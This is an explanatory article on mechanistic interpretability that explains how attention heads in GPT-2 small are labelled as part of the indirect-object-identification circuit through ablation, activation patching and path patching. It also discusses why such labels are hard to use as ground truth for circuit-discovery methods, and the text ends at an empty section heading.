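# Ground-truth circuit labels in small transformers: how heads are assigned to a circuit, and why it is hard to validate interpretability methods against the result

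## What a circuit label is and what it is used for

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how the numbers inside a trained neural network combine to produce its output. Training sets those numbers automatically, and nobody records what any part of the network is for, so researchers have to work backwards. They often describe their results as a circuit, a small part of the network that they claim carries out one particular behaviour, such as picking the right name to end a sentence. A circuit label is the smallest part of such a claim, a yes-or-no statement about whether a given component belongs to the circuit.

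Researchers use these labels to describe how a model does something and to grade automatic methods that search for circuits, treating the labels as ground truth. The second use causes most of the problems, because there is no independent source of correct labels for a network trained in the ordinary way.

### Inside a transformer

Circuit research mostly concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Researchers most often study GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Much of its appeal is that it is tiny by current standards, so one can run thousands of experiments on it with little compute.

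A transformer language model takes in text and scores every possible next token, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. For each token in the text, the model holds a vector (a list of several hundred numbers in a model of this size) that at first encodes only the token's identity and position. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small, and each layer changes it only by adding to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It describes the stream as a communication channel because the stream does no processing itself, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back into it.

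The first of the two parts of each layer is a set of attention heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 small has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers, or 144 in all. Researchers name a head by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.9 is the tenth head of the tenth layer. A head moves information between token positions. For position i, it computes a weight A_ij for each position j up to and including i, then adds the sum over j of A_ij · W_O W_V x_j to the residual stream at i. Here x_j is the vector at position j, and W_O and W_V are matrices that belong to the head. The weights A_ij form the head's attention pattern and are computed using two other matrices. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can therefore study where a head takes information from separately from what it takes. In the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store ...", a head might draw mostly on "Mary" and add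 a vector at the final "to" that raises the score of "Mary" as the next word.

The other part of the layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of artificial neurons that transforms the vector at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the usual account, in which heads primarily route and combine information across positions, while MLPs often transform it or retrieve facts. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into logits, one raw score per token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts these to probabilities.

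### The transformer as a graph

A stack of layers suggests a chain in which layer 8 feeds layer 9 and nothing else. The residual stream makes that picture misleading. Since every component adds its output to a running sum, the input to head 9.9 is the initial embedding plus the output of every head and every MLP in layers 0 to 8. One can write that input out as a list of terms, and each term is then a connection that an experimenter can alter while leaving the others alone. (A rescaling step called layer normalisation makes the sum slightly less clean than this. Elhage and colleagues fold most of it into the neighbouring weights.)

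One can draw the transformer as a directed graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs, with an edge from each component to every later one. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) calls this the factorised view and notes that it is equivalent to the ordinary layer-by-layer view. The choice of view affects which interventions are easy to state.

The size of the graph depends on how finely one divides the model. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives about 32,000 edges for GPT-2 small. Simple counting produces that number if each head has three separate inputs (the query and key, which determine its attention pattern, and the value, which it moves). If each head has one input, the count is about 11,600. One can also split each head by token position, so that head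 9.9 at "to" and head 9.9 at "store" are different nodes. All of these divisions are legitimate, and a label means little unless one knows which division it uses.

The meaning of "circuit" has changed with the choice of nodes and edges. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, used the word for image-recognition networks, where the nodes were features (directions in the space of neuron activations, such as a curve detector) and the edges were the weights between them. Later work on language models mostly uses coarser nodes, namely whole heads and MLPs. In both cases a circuit is a subgraph plus a claim about it, which Miller and colleagues hedge by writing that the subgraph "is alleged to" implement the behaviour.

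### The indirect object task and its experiments

The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small does indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A model can solve this by finding all the names so far, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

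IOI remains in use four years later, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives some of the reasons: the single-token answer is easy to score, researchers can vary the sentences in a controlled way, and there is existing literature to compare against. A fair amount of this is path dependence, since having a published circuit attracts further work to a task.

To measure how well the model does, researchers usually take the logit difference, which for this sentence is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, such as the effect of a component that only registers that some name should come next. The ratio of the two names' probabilities is e raised to the logit difference. Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56, and at that value the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability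 of "John". The right name outscored the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* puts the same model's accuracy at roughly 80%. Both figures may be right, because the 99.3% figure only requires the right name to outscore the wrong one, even if a third word outscores both, and the 80% figure presumably requires more.

Researchers compare two prompts to locate a behaviour inside the model, because performance alone doesn't show where it happens. The clean prompt calls for the behaviour, as the John-and-Mary sentence does. The corrupted prompt keeps the structure but changes the answer or leaves it undefined. Miller and colleagues give the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", where no name repeats, so neither Gary nor Nora is the right continuation.

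Ablation means replacing a component's activation (its output during a run) to remove the information it carries. Suppose head 9.9 adds a vector at the final "to" that raises the score of "Mary". Zero ablation replaces that vector with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many sentences with three different names, which removes the information about which name to produce but may keep the information that a name belongs there. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on one other sentence, such as the one about Gary, Nora and Naomi. If the logit difference then falls a lot, the head contributed something that the rest of the model did not make up for.

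Activation patching is the same kind of operation, with the emphasis on where the replacement comes from. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, describes it as two prompts and three runs. For IOI, one runs the model on the corrupted sentence and stores the output of head 9.9, runs it on the clean sentence to get the normal logit difference, and then runs the clean sentence again with the stored output in place of the head's own. One can also copy a clean activation into a corrupted run to see how much of the preference for "Mary" comes back. The terminology is inconsistent. Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names, and Miller and colleagues treat patching as one type of ablation.

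Ablation also lets one run a circuit. Wang and colleagues define a circuit's output as the output of the full model with every node outside the circuit ablated. A label of "no" therefore means that the experimenter may overwrite the component and the model should still show the behaviour.

### What the labels are for

Wang and colleagues use the IOI labels to describe what 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads do. They sort these heads into seven classes by function and map the classes onto the steps of finding, dropping and outputting names. The circuit contains 18% of the graph's nodes if each node is a head, but 1.1% if each node is a head at one position in the sentence, because most of the 26 heads matter at only one position.

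A good circuit description should help predict the model's behavior. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. They tested this by adding a short sentence, "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model then scored the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, against 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the errors did not come simply from adding a sentence. Wang and colleagues concede that these examples could have been found without the circuit, with enough effort, and I think most readers would agree. The result fits the description but does not test any individual label. More recently, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth,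 Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that uses a discovered circuit to choose which parts of a model to prune, edit, steer or fine-tune.

The other use is testing algorithms that find circuits automatically, which were developed because finding a circuit by hand is slow. Conmy and colleagues built an algorithm that searches for the connections in a circuit, and tested it on circuits from earlier papers. They labeled every edge of the model positive if it was in the published circuit and negative if it was not. For IOI, 1,041 edges were positive. They then ran the algorithm at many thresholds, from strict to lenient, and compared the share of positive edges it found with the share of negative edges it wrongly included. The AUROC summarizes the resulting curve in a single number. This makes circuit discovery look like an ordinary classification problem in which the published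 labels are the correct answers.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) used published circuit analyses to evaluate an AI agent. The agent received the components of six published circuits and ran experiments to work out what each component does. A second AI model then compared the agent's explanations with the published ones. Since the agent already knew which components were in each circuit, the comparison covered only their roles. A published role description can be wrong even when the component is correctly labelled as part of the circuit. Some of the disagreements did cast doubt on the published descriptions. For example, an earlier paper had described head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, another small language model, as a previous-token head, meaning one that attends to the token just before. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 samples of general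 text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

The list of heads in a circuit can change from one paper to the next. Wang and colleagues list 26 heads in seven groups for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, but a later study by Haklay and colleagues lists 18 in six. The difference matches the size of one group, the eight backup heads, which take over a function only when an experimenter ablates the heads that normally perform it. The later study presumably left that group out, which is defensible, but a method that returned those eight heads would score better against the list of 26 and worse against the list of 18.

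### Two kinds of ground truth

Researchers use "ground truth" for two different things. A reference circuit is one that people found in a trained model through experiments like those above, and that others then adopted as the standard. A built-in circuit is one that the model's makers know because they compiled or trained the model to implement it. Conmy and colleagues used both kinds in one comparison, with three circuits that researchers had found in language models and two in tiny transformers that a tool called Tracr had compiled from short programs.

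When a circuit is built into a model, the correct labels are known, but the model may be unlike anything that ordinary training produces. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of the weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, so they trained a set of more realistic models around prescribed circuits.

A reference circuit records what researchers found in a real model, and their findings may be wrong. Conmy and colleagues say that the published circuits they use as their standard probably include edges that don't belong and miss others that matter. If a discovery method returns an edge outside the reference circuit, it is scored as an error, even though the original researchers may have overlooked that edge. The "no" labels seem to me less reliable than the "yes" labels, because many of them record only that nobody found an effect, or that nobody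 looked. For example, Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running throughout their main experiments and labelled only heads, but they also report that the model can no longer do the task when every MLP after the first is ablated. They left MLPs out of the IOI circuit because of the scope they chose, so anyone who treats the missing MLPs as negatives will mark correct answers wrong.

More careful experiments can improve a reference circuit, but those experiments need checking too. Gupta and colleagues argue that validating a procedure for checking circuits would require testing whether it distinguishes true circuits from false ones, and nobody has the true circuits for the trained models that people care about.

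## Choosing the prompts, the intervention and the metric

To determine whether head 9.9 belongs to the IOI circuit, a researcher has to choose a corrupted prompt, decide what to overwrite and with what, and pick a metric for the effect. Two researchers can make all of these choices sensibly and still label the same head differently.

### Six choices behind every ablation

Miller and colleagues split the intervention into six choices. Granularity is the size of the model's pieces, from whole layers through heads and MLPs to single neurons. Component type is whether one overwrites a node, an edge or a whole path. Overwriting head 9.9 as a node affects every later component, while overwriting one of its outgoing edges affects only one. Overwriting a path isolates a chain of components from input to output, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing them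 all is rarely practical.

The replacement value is the vector that goes in, such as zeros or an average. One can overwrite head 9.9 at every token position or only at the final "to". The direction is either corrupting parts of a clean run or restoring parts of a corrupted one. The set of components to intervene on is either the circuit itself or everything outside it.

An example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows why component type matters. Suppose patching either head A or head B changes the output. A may affect the output only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B reads A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Node patching gives the same result in both cases. Path patching distinguishes them because A has a direct connection to the output only in the second case.

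Miller and colleagues applied their scheme to seven published studies. Two are the IOI analysis by Wang and colleagues and the automatic search by Conmy and colleagues. The other five are on gender bias (Vig et al., 2020), factual recall (Meng et al., 2022), completing Python documentation (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023), choosing a later year to end a date range (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), and recalling which sport an athlete plays (Nanda et al., 2023).

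| Study | Granularity | Component | Replacement value | Token positions | Direction | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Heads, neurons | Node | Resample (clean) | All | Restore | Circuit |
| Meng and colleagues | Layers | Node | Resample (clean) | Specific | Restore | Circuit |
| Wang and colleagues | Heads | Path to discover, node to evaluate | Mean | Specific | Corrupt | Everything else |
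| Conmy and colleagues | Heads, MLPs | Edge | Resample (corrupted) | All | Corrupt | Everything else |
| Heimersheim and Janiak | Heads | Node | Resample (clean) | Specific to discover, all to evaluate | Restore | Circuit |
| Hanna and colleagues | Heads, MLPs | Path | Resample (corrupted) | All | Corrupt | Everything else |
| Nanda and colleagues | Heads, MLPs | Path | Resample (corrupted) | Specific | Corrupt | Everything else |

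No two rows match, but direction and set vary together. Three studies restore the circuit in a corrupted run, and four corrupt everything outside the circuit in a clean run. Both designs test whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but the second is stricter. Restored heads write into the residual stream, so the clean signal can also reach the output along edges outside the circuit. Corrupting everything else blocks those routes. No row uses the other two combinations, which test whether the behaviour depends on the circuit. If it does, corrupting the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and restoring everything except the circuit should leave the model still failing.

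Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit defined as a list of edges should be tested by overwriting edges, and that if the circuit specifies token positions, the test should distinguish between those positions. The other choices often have no clearly correct option, and the measured faithfulness of the IOI circuit varies widely depending on which one a researcher picks.

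### What the corrupted prompt can reveal

The choice of prompts comes before the other six choices. Patching between two prompts can only find components that handle a difference between them. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that deal with which person the sentence is about. It misses components that register that the answer should be a country, because that is true of both prompts.

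For IOI there are several reasonable ways to corrupt a sentence whose names run John, Mary, John. Heimersheim and Nanda list what each lets one trace:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | Both the identity and the position of the right name |
| Mary, John, Mary | The identity of the right name, whose position stays fixed |
| John, Mary, Alice | Whatever depends on a name occurring twice |
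| Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the components relevant to the task |

The choice of corruption can greatly change which heads are labeled as part of a circuit. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time in corrupted IOI runs, averaging over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across all heads. When they corrupted only the second "John", they missed most of the three name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. A researcher who corrupted only the second "John" would therefore have left most of these heads out of the IOI circuit, although they are among its most central heads.

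Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt when searching for components, because they narrow down what each component does. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. Using the same corruption for both may leave part of the claim about the circuit untested.

### What each replacement value removes

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses a decomposition that makes the common ablations easy to compare. Write a head's output on prompt x as

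h(x) = μ + δ(x),

where μ is its average output over some reference set of prompts and δ(x) is how far this prompt departs from the average. Zero ablation removes both terms. Mean ablation keeps μ and removes δ(x). In the same notation, resample ablation keeps μ and swaps δ(x) for δ(x′), the departure on another prompt.

If the reference prompts are all IOI sentences, μ can retain everything they share, including that a name should come next, leaving only the choice of name in δ(x). Mean and resample ablation therefore define a narrower task than zero ablation. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if it should include only the mechanism that selects which name. In a compiled model, they found an edge that belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

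Zero ablation can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the information a head carries, so it is not simply a more thorough test. Later components learned to work with inputs that contain the head's mean output μ, and they may fail when it is removed. Mean and resample ablation keep the activations closer to normal, but they make the label depend on the reference prompts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes replacing the component with the constant that minimises the ablated model's expected loss. Neither zero nor the mean can give a lower expected loss than this constant, so the remaining loss is not due to a poor choice of constant. Li and Janson report that the method produces smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablations do.

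Noise ablation adds random numbers to the embeddings of key tokens, rather than replacing a head's output, and the effects spread through the model. In Zhang and Nanda's version, the noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. It removes the identity of the word, but it also produces an input unlike any in the model's training data.

Zhang and Nanda found signs that this matters. On clean IOI prompts, the name movers place 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". When the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the pattern is the same except that the two names switch roles. Under noise, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. This recovered all of the lost logit difference after a name swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only 0.49 after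 noise. Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although on clean prompts the head helps by detecting that "John" has appeared before. They call the evidence tentative but recommend swapping words wherever a suitable replacement exists.

The replacement value does not always change the result. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed circuits for six tasks from five models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, once with zeros and once with means. Across 180 combinations of model, circuit and task, the two sets of accuracy drops correlated at r = 0.97. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports similar drops with both, about 41% with zeros and 36% with means, for the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for school maths problems.

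However, a pilot in *Thinking Sparks!* on a 1.5-billion-parameter model found that mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of five heads from another, so the study used zero ablation instead. The agreement elsewhere also gives limited support for labels, because both comparisons measured the damage from removing components that some other procedure had already selected, without testing whether the two ablations would select the same components. And many of Li and Subramani's circuits consist largely of MLPs (over 90% in the two Gemma models, with one of their two discovery methods), so a correlation across whole circuits is weak evidence about individual heads.

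### Corrupting is not the reverse of restoring

Raw logit differences vary from prompt to prompt, so researchers usually rescale an effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Suppose that the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, a gap of 6. Copying the corrupted output of one head into the clean run lowers the difference to 1.5. The head's normalised effect is

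(3 − 1.5) / (3 − (−3)) = 0.25,

so corrupting this one head costs a quarter of the gap. Zhang and Nanda work in the other direction. They start from the corrupted run, restore one head, and measure how much of the gap comes back. If restoring the head had raised the difference from −3 to 1.5, its effect would be (1.5 − (−3)) / 6 = 0.75. The same patched value of 1.5 means a modest effect in one experiment and a large one in the other, so a table of patched values is uninterpretable without the direction.

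If corrupting a head removes a quarter of the gap, restoring that head does not necessarily recover a quarter. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a toy circuit in which components A and B feed into C, and only C connects to the output.

Suppose first that C works only if A and B both do (an AND). Corrupting either one alone in the clean run breaks the behaviour, so each has an effect of 1 on the scale above, and the experimenter finds both. If the experimenter starts from the corrupted run instead, restoring either one alone achieves nothing because the other is still corrupted, so both score 0.

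If C needs only one of A and B (an OR), the results are reversed. Corrupting either one alone changes nothing because the other is enough, so neither shows up. Restoring either one alone brings the behaviour back, so both show up. C shows up in all of these experiments.

Trained transformers contain approximate versions of both. Heads in series, where one depends on another's output, behave like an AND. Backup heads behave like an OR, but they usually compensate only partly for a lost component. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost component's contribution, leaving 30% visible. That is often enough to detect a head, but it makes an important head look minor.

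Restoring also tends to identify only a cross-section of the circuit, enough to produce the answer from that point on, while corrupting can identify the whole chain. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination and raises the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, because its clean activation already reflects what the head did upstream, so the head scores nothing even though it is essential.

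Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, work out how this affects automatic methods, most of which only use corruption. Suppose a search tests connections one by one, leaves the unneeded ones corrupted, and reaches an OR between A and B. Corrupting A doesn't change the output, so the search drops A. Corrupting B as well makes the output collapse, so it keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have dropped B and kept A. The algorithm is correct by its own standard either way, but the order of the search determines which component is included in the circuit.

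Chen and colleagues propose running the search in both directions. They class connections found only under corruption as AND, those found only under restoration as OR, and those found under both as ADDER, meaning that their contributions add. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the OR connections into a given component came almost exclusively from heads to which Wang and colleagues had assigned the same function, while AND connections typically came from heads with different functions. This is better evidence for the classes than Chen and colleagues' other check, which found that removing a single OR connection had little effect. That result was to be expected, because a connection is classed as OR only if corrupting it had no detectable effect. The sorting also assumes that the two searches return similar numbers of connections. If one returns far more, some additive connections are misclassified.

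Chen and colleagues found that deleting the combined circuit damaged the model more than deleting a circuit with the same number of connections found by corruption alone. The two circuits performed about equally well when run in isolation, so a standard faithfulness test would not have revealed that the corruption-only circuit was missing half of its OR pairs.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) build the distinction into how they select heads. They gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 copies of the symbols B and C, and measured how the logit difference between two answer words shifted as the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. A removal score measures how much of the shift disappears when they zero a set of heads. A recovery score measures how closely they can reproduce the shift by inserting those heads' average outputs from the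 other count. Choosing heads by both scores, rather than by their sensitivity-only baseline, raised recovery by 0.083 to 0.111 in three of four symbol orders and lowered removal by 0.018 to 0.049, so the two criteria favour somewhat different heads.

The order of the symbols mattered even more than the criterion. A single head accounted for 91% of the removal and 97% of the recovery when all the Bs came first, while twelve heads together accounted for only 66% and 76% when all the Cs came first.

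### Logit difference, probability and KL divergence

Zhang and Nanda compared three ways to measure the effect of a patch. One is the logit difference. Another is the probability of the right answer. The third is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's whole output distribution P with the clean one:

D(P_clean ‖ P) = Σ P_clean(t) · log( P_clean(t) / P(t) ),

with the sum running over every token t in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows with any departure.

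Probability is the most intuitive of these metrics but the least suited to finding heads, because heads add to logits and probability depends on logits exponentially. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. A head's apparent importance therefore depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Zhang and Nanda saw this when they patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The effects at the subject's last token added up to 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Using probability therefore makes the fact lookup seem much more concentrated at the last subject token.

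Probability also has a floor at zero, which hides heads that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues found two such heads in the IOI circuit, 10.7 and 11.10. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, short of their detection threshold of −0.027, so probability missed it, although the logit difference detected it in the same experiment. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the average probability fell to 0.0005 and this metric missed both heads, while the logit difference still detected them.

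The logit difference also has weaknesses. The corrupted model strongly prefers the wrong name, so a patch that merely damages the model and flattens its predictions will shrink that preference, which looks like partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. A circuit that leaves out harmful heads can also match or exceed the full model's logit difference while omitting other heads that help. KL divergence detects this because it penalises a departure in either direction, but it also registers changes unrelated to the task, such as a shift between two wrong words.

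Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for locating components and regard KL divergence as reasonable for discovering circuits. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust the logit difference most, but they suggest computing several metrics, since running the model takes most of the compute. They are wary of using accuracy as a metric in exploratory work because it changes only when an answer crosses a threshold, and most heads contribute too little to change the answer on their own.

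### When a single-head ablation supports a causal claim

Even after these choices are made, an error in the code can make an ablation fail. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 small and found that it did not ablate them.

GPT-2's attention layer places the outputs of its twelve heads side by side in one long vector, 64 numbers per head, and multiplies the vector by a matrix that mixes them. Removing one head requires zeroing its 64 numbers before the multiplication. The program zeroed 64 numbers afterwards, when each number was already a mix of all twelve heads. This mistake is easy to make because the attention layer returns the mixed vector, and the program still runs and produces a plausible ranking of heads.

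Huang compared the faulty method with the correct one on a copying task. Each prompt consists of four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model should continue with the fourth. Huang used half of the 200 prompts to choose heads and the other half to measure their effects. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the two methods were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the methods shared none of their five most important heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the correlation was 0.001 and the top five heads again did not overlap.

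The study also shows how accuracy hides effects at both ends of its range. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and 0.0% of a set of simple additions. No ablation can lower a score of zero, and near the top, accuracy can register serious damage but misses any loss of confidence that leaves the right word ranked first. Confidence had plenty of room to fall on the copying prompts, where the mean log-probability of the right word was −0.83, equivalent to a probability of about 44%. Huang therefore ranked the heads by log-probability, which can change freely at both ends of the accuracy range.

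Removing any five heads does some harm. To account for this, Huang selected the five heads with the largest effects on the first half of the prompts, then used the second half to compare them with two controls, each made of 1,000 random draws of five heads. The first control drew heads from anywhere in the model, and the second drew them from the same layers as the selected heads. On average, ablating a selected head lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412, which cuts its probability by about a third. The averages were 0.029 for the first control and 0.051 for the second. No draw from either control matched the selected heads, so the effect is real and holds on new prompts.

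It is much less clear whether the heads are specific to copying. Huang subtracted each head's effect on the addition problems from its effect on copying, and compared the result with that of random heads. The difference was larger for the selected heads, but the p-value was 0.078. In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the outcome, the p-value rose to 0.274. The same test in DistilGPT2 gave a p-value of 0.001, so the failure may be specific to GPT-2 small or to the use of addition as the comparison.

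The five heads are 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0, and Huang does not claim that they carry out the copying. The three in layer 0 could hardly do so alone, because the known mechanism for this kind of copying needs a head that reads the output of an earlier one. They may supply something needed for copying in particular or for nearly everything the model does. Huang used only zero ablation, which removes a head's constant output as well as the part that varies with the input, so general disruption could explain the result. Mean ablation would have been the obvious way to check this.

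Li and Subramani found a similar difficulty with whole circuits in larger models. On most tasks, zeroing the task's circuit of heads and MLPs hurt performance more than zeroing a random set of the same size and composition. But with one of their two discovery methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points.

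## Deciding which heads belong to the circuit

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by working backward from the output. They first found the heads that act on the output directly, then the heads that feed those, and repeated this back to the first layer, rather than ablating all 144 heads and keeping the ones with the largest effects. Most of their labels therefore include a claim about which later component the head feeds. The drawback is that if the search misses a late head, it also misses the early heads that feed only that one.

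### Path patching in four runs

Their tool for this was path patching, which they introduced in the same paper. They paired each IOI sentence with a corrupted copy that has three unrelated names. To test whether a head h acts directly on a later component r, they ran the model four times:

1. Run the three-name sentence and store the output of h.
2. Run the IOI sentence and store the output of every head.
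3. Run the IOI sentence again, but give h its output from run 1 and hold every other head at its output from run 2. Record what r would now receive.
4. Run the IOI sentence a last time, give r the recorded input, and let everything after r respond normally. Measure the change in the logit difference.

Run 3 holds the other heads fixed, so h cannot affect r through them. It can still affect r through MLPs, which are not held fixed. A "direct" effect here means one that passes through no other head. Wang and colleagues averaged each effect over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

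The receiver r can be the final residual stream or a single input of a later head. Patching into the later head's query or key tests whether h affects where that head attends, and patching into its value tests whether h affects what information that head moves.

### From the output back to the first layer

Wang and colleagues began with the final residual stream at "to", the last word of the John-and-Mary sentence. Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large direct effect on it. Patching any of the three name movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) made the logit difference drop sharply. The more these heads attend to a name, the more they raise its logit.

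Patching head 10.7 or 11.10, the two that work against the right answer, raised the logit difference. These heads lower the logit of whichever name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. The researchers speculate that such heads make the model less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They searched only for heads that affect the name movers' queries. They skipped the values because name movers seem to copy whatever they attend to, and the keys because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key probably holds little information about the task. They found heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". Wang and colleagues named these four the S-inhibition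 heads, where S stands for the subject of the second clause, John.

To work out what information the S-inhibition heads pass on, Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Some of these sentences repeated a different name, and some swapped the positions of the first "John" and "Mary". Let s_tok be 1 if the inserted outputs carry the original repeated name, 0 if they carry an unrelated name and −1 if they carry "Mary". Let s_pos be 1 if they carry the original position of the first "John" and −1 if they carry the swapped one. The logit difference is then roughly

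2.31 · s_pos + 0.99 · s_tok,

with a mean error of 7% of its normal value. Swapping only the position took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name. Swapping only the name left it at 1.77. The S-inhibition heads therefore mainly pass on where the repeated name first appeared.

However, these heads attend mostly to the second "John", not the first, so an earlier head must have written the position of the first "John" into the second. Wang and colleagues found four candidates by path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which they called duplicate token heads, attend from the second "John" back to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the word just after the first "John", which is "and" in this sentence.

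An induction head typically attends to the word after an earlier occurrence of the current word, which helps the model continue repeated sequences. When a text contains A B and later A again, the head attends to B and raises B's score. It relies on a previous token head in an earlier layer, which records at B's position that the token before it was A. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for heads that affect the keys of 5.5 and 6.9 at "and", and found two previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11.

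Predicting "and" as the next word would not help the model here, so the induction heads must do something else. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate token heads with their outputs on sentences where the names were in different positions. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Using outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions reduced it by less than 8% as much. Both groups of heads therefore supply the position of the first "John", although Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the induction heads encode it.

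Finally, they checked for heads they had missed. Since most of these functions have several heads, they ablated all three name movers at once to look for more. The logit difference fell by only 5%. With the name movers still ablated, they repeated the search for heads that act directly on the output. Heads that had contributed only slightly before were now the main contributors, and the researchers added eight of them to the circuit as backup name movers.

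| Group | Heads | Evidence that admitted them |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Patching their direct path to the output lowers the logit difference |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Patching their direct path to the output raises it |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Effect through the name movers' queries |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 3.0 | Effect through the S-inhibition heads' values |
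| | 0.10 | Effect through the S-inhibition heads' keys |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 6.9 | Effect through the S-inhibition heads' values |
| | 5.8, 5.9 | Effect through the S-inhibition heads' keys |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Effect through the induction heads' keys |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Direct effect above 2% once the name movers are ablated |

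### Where judgement enters

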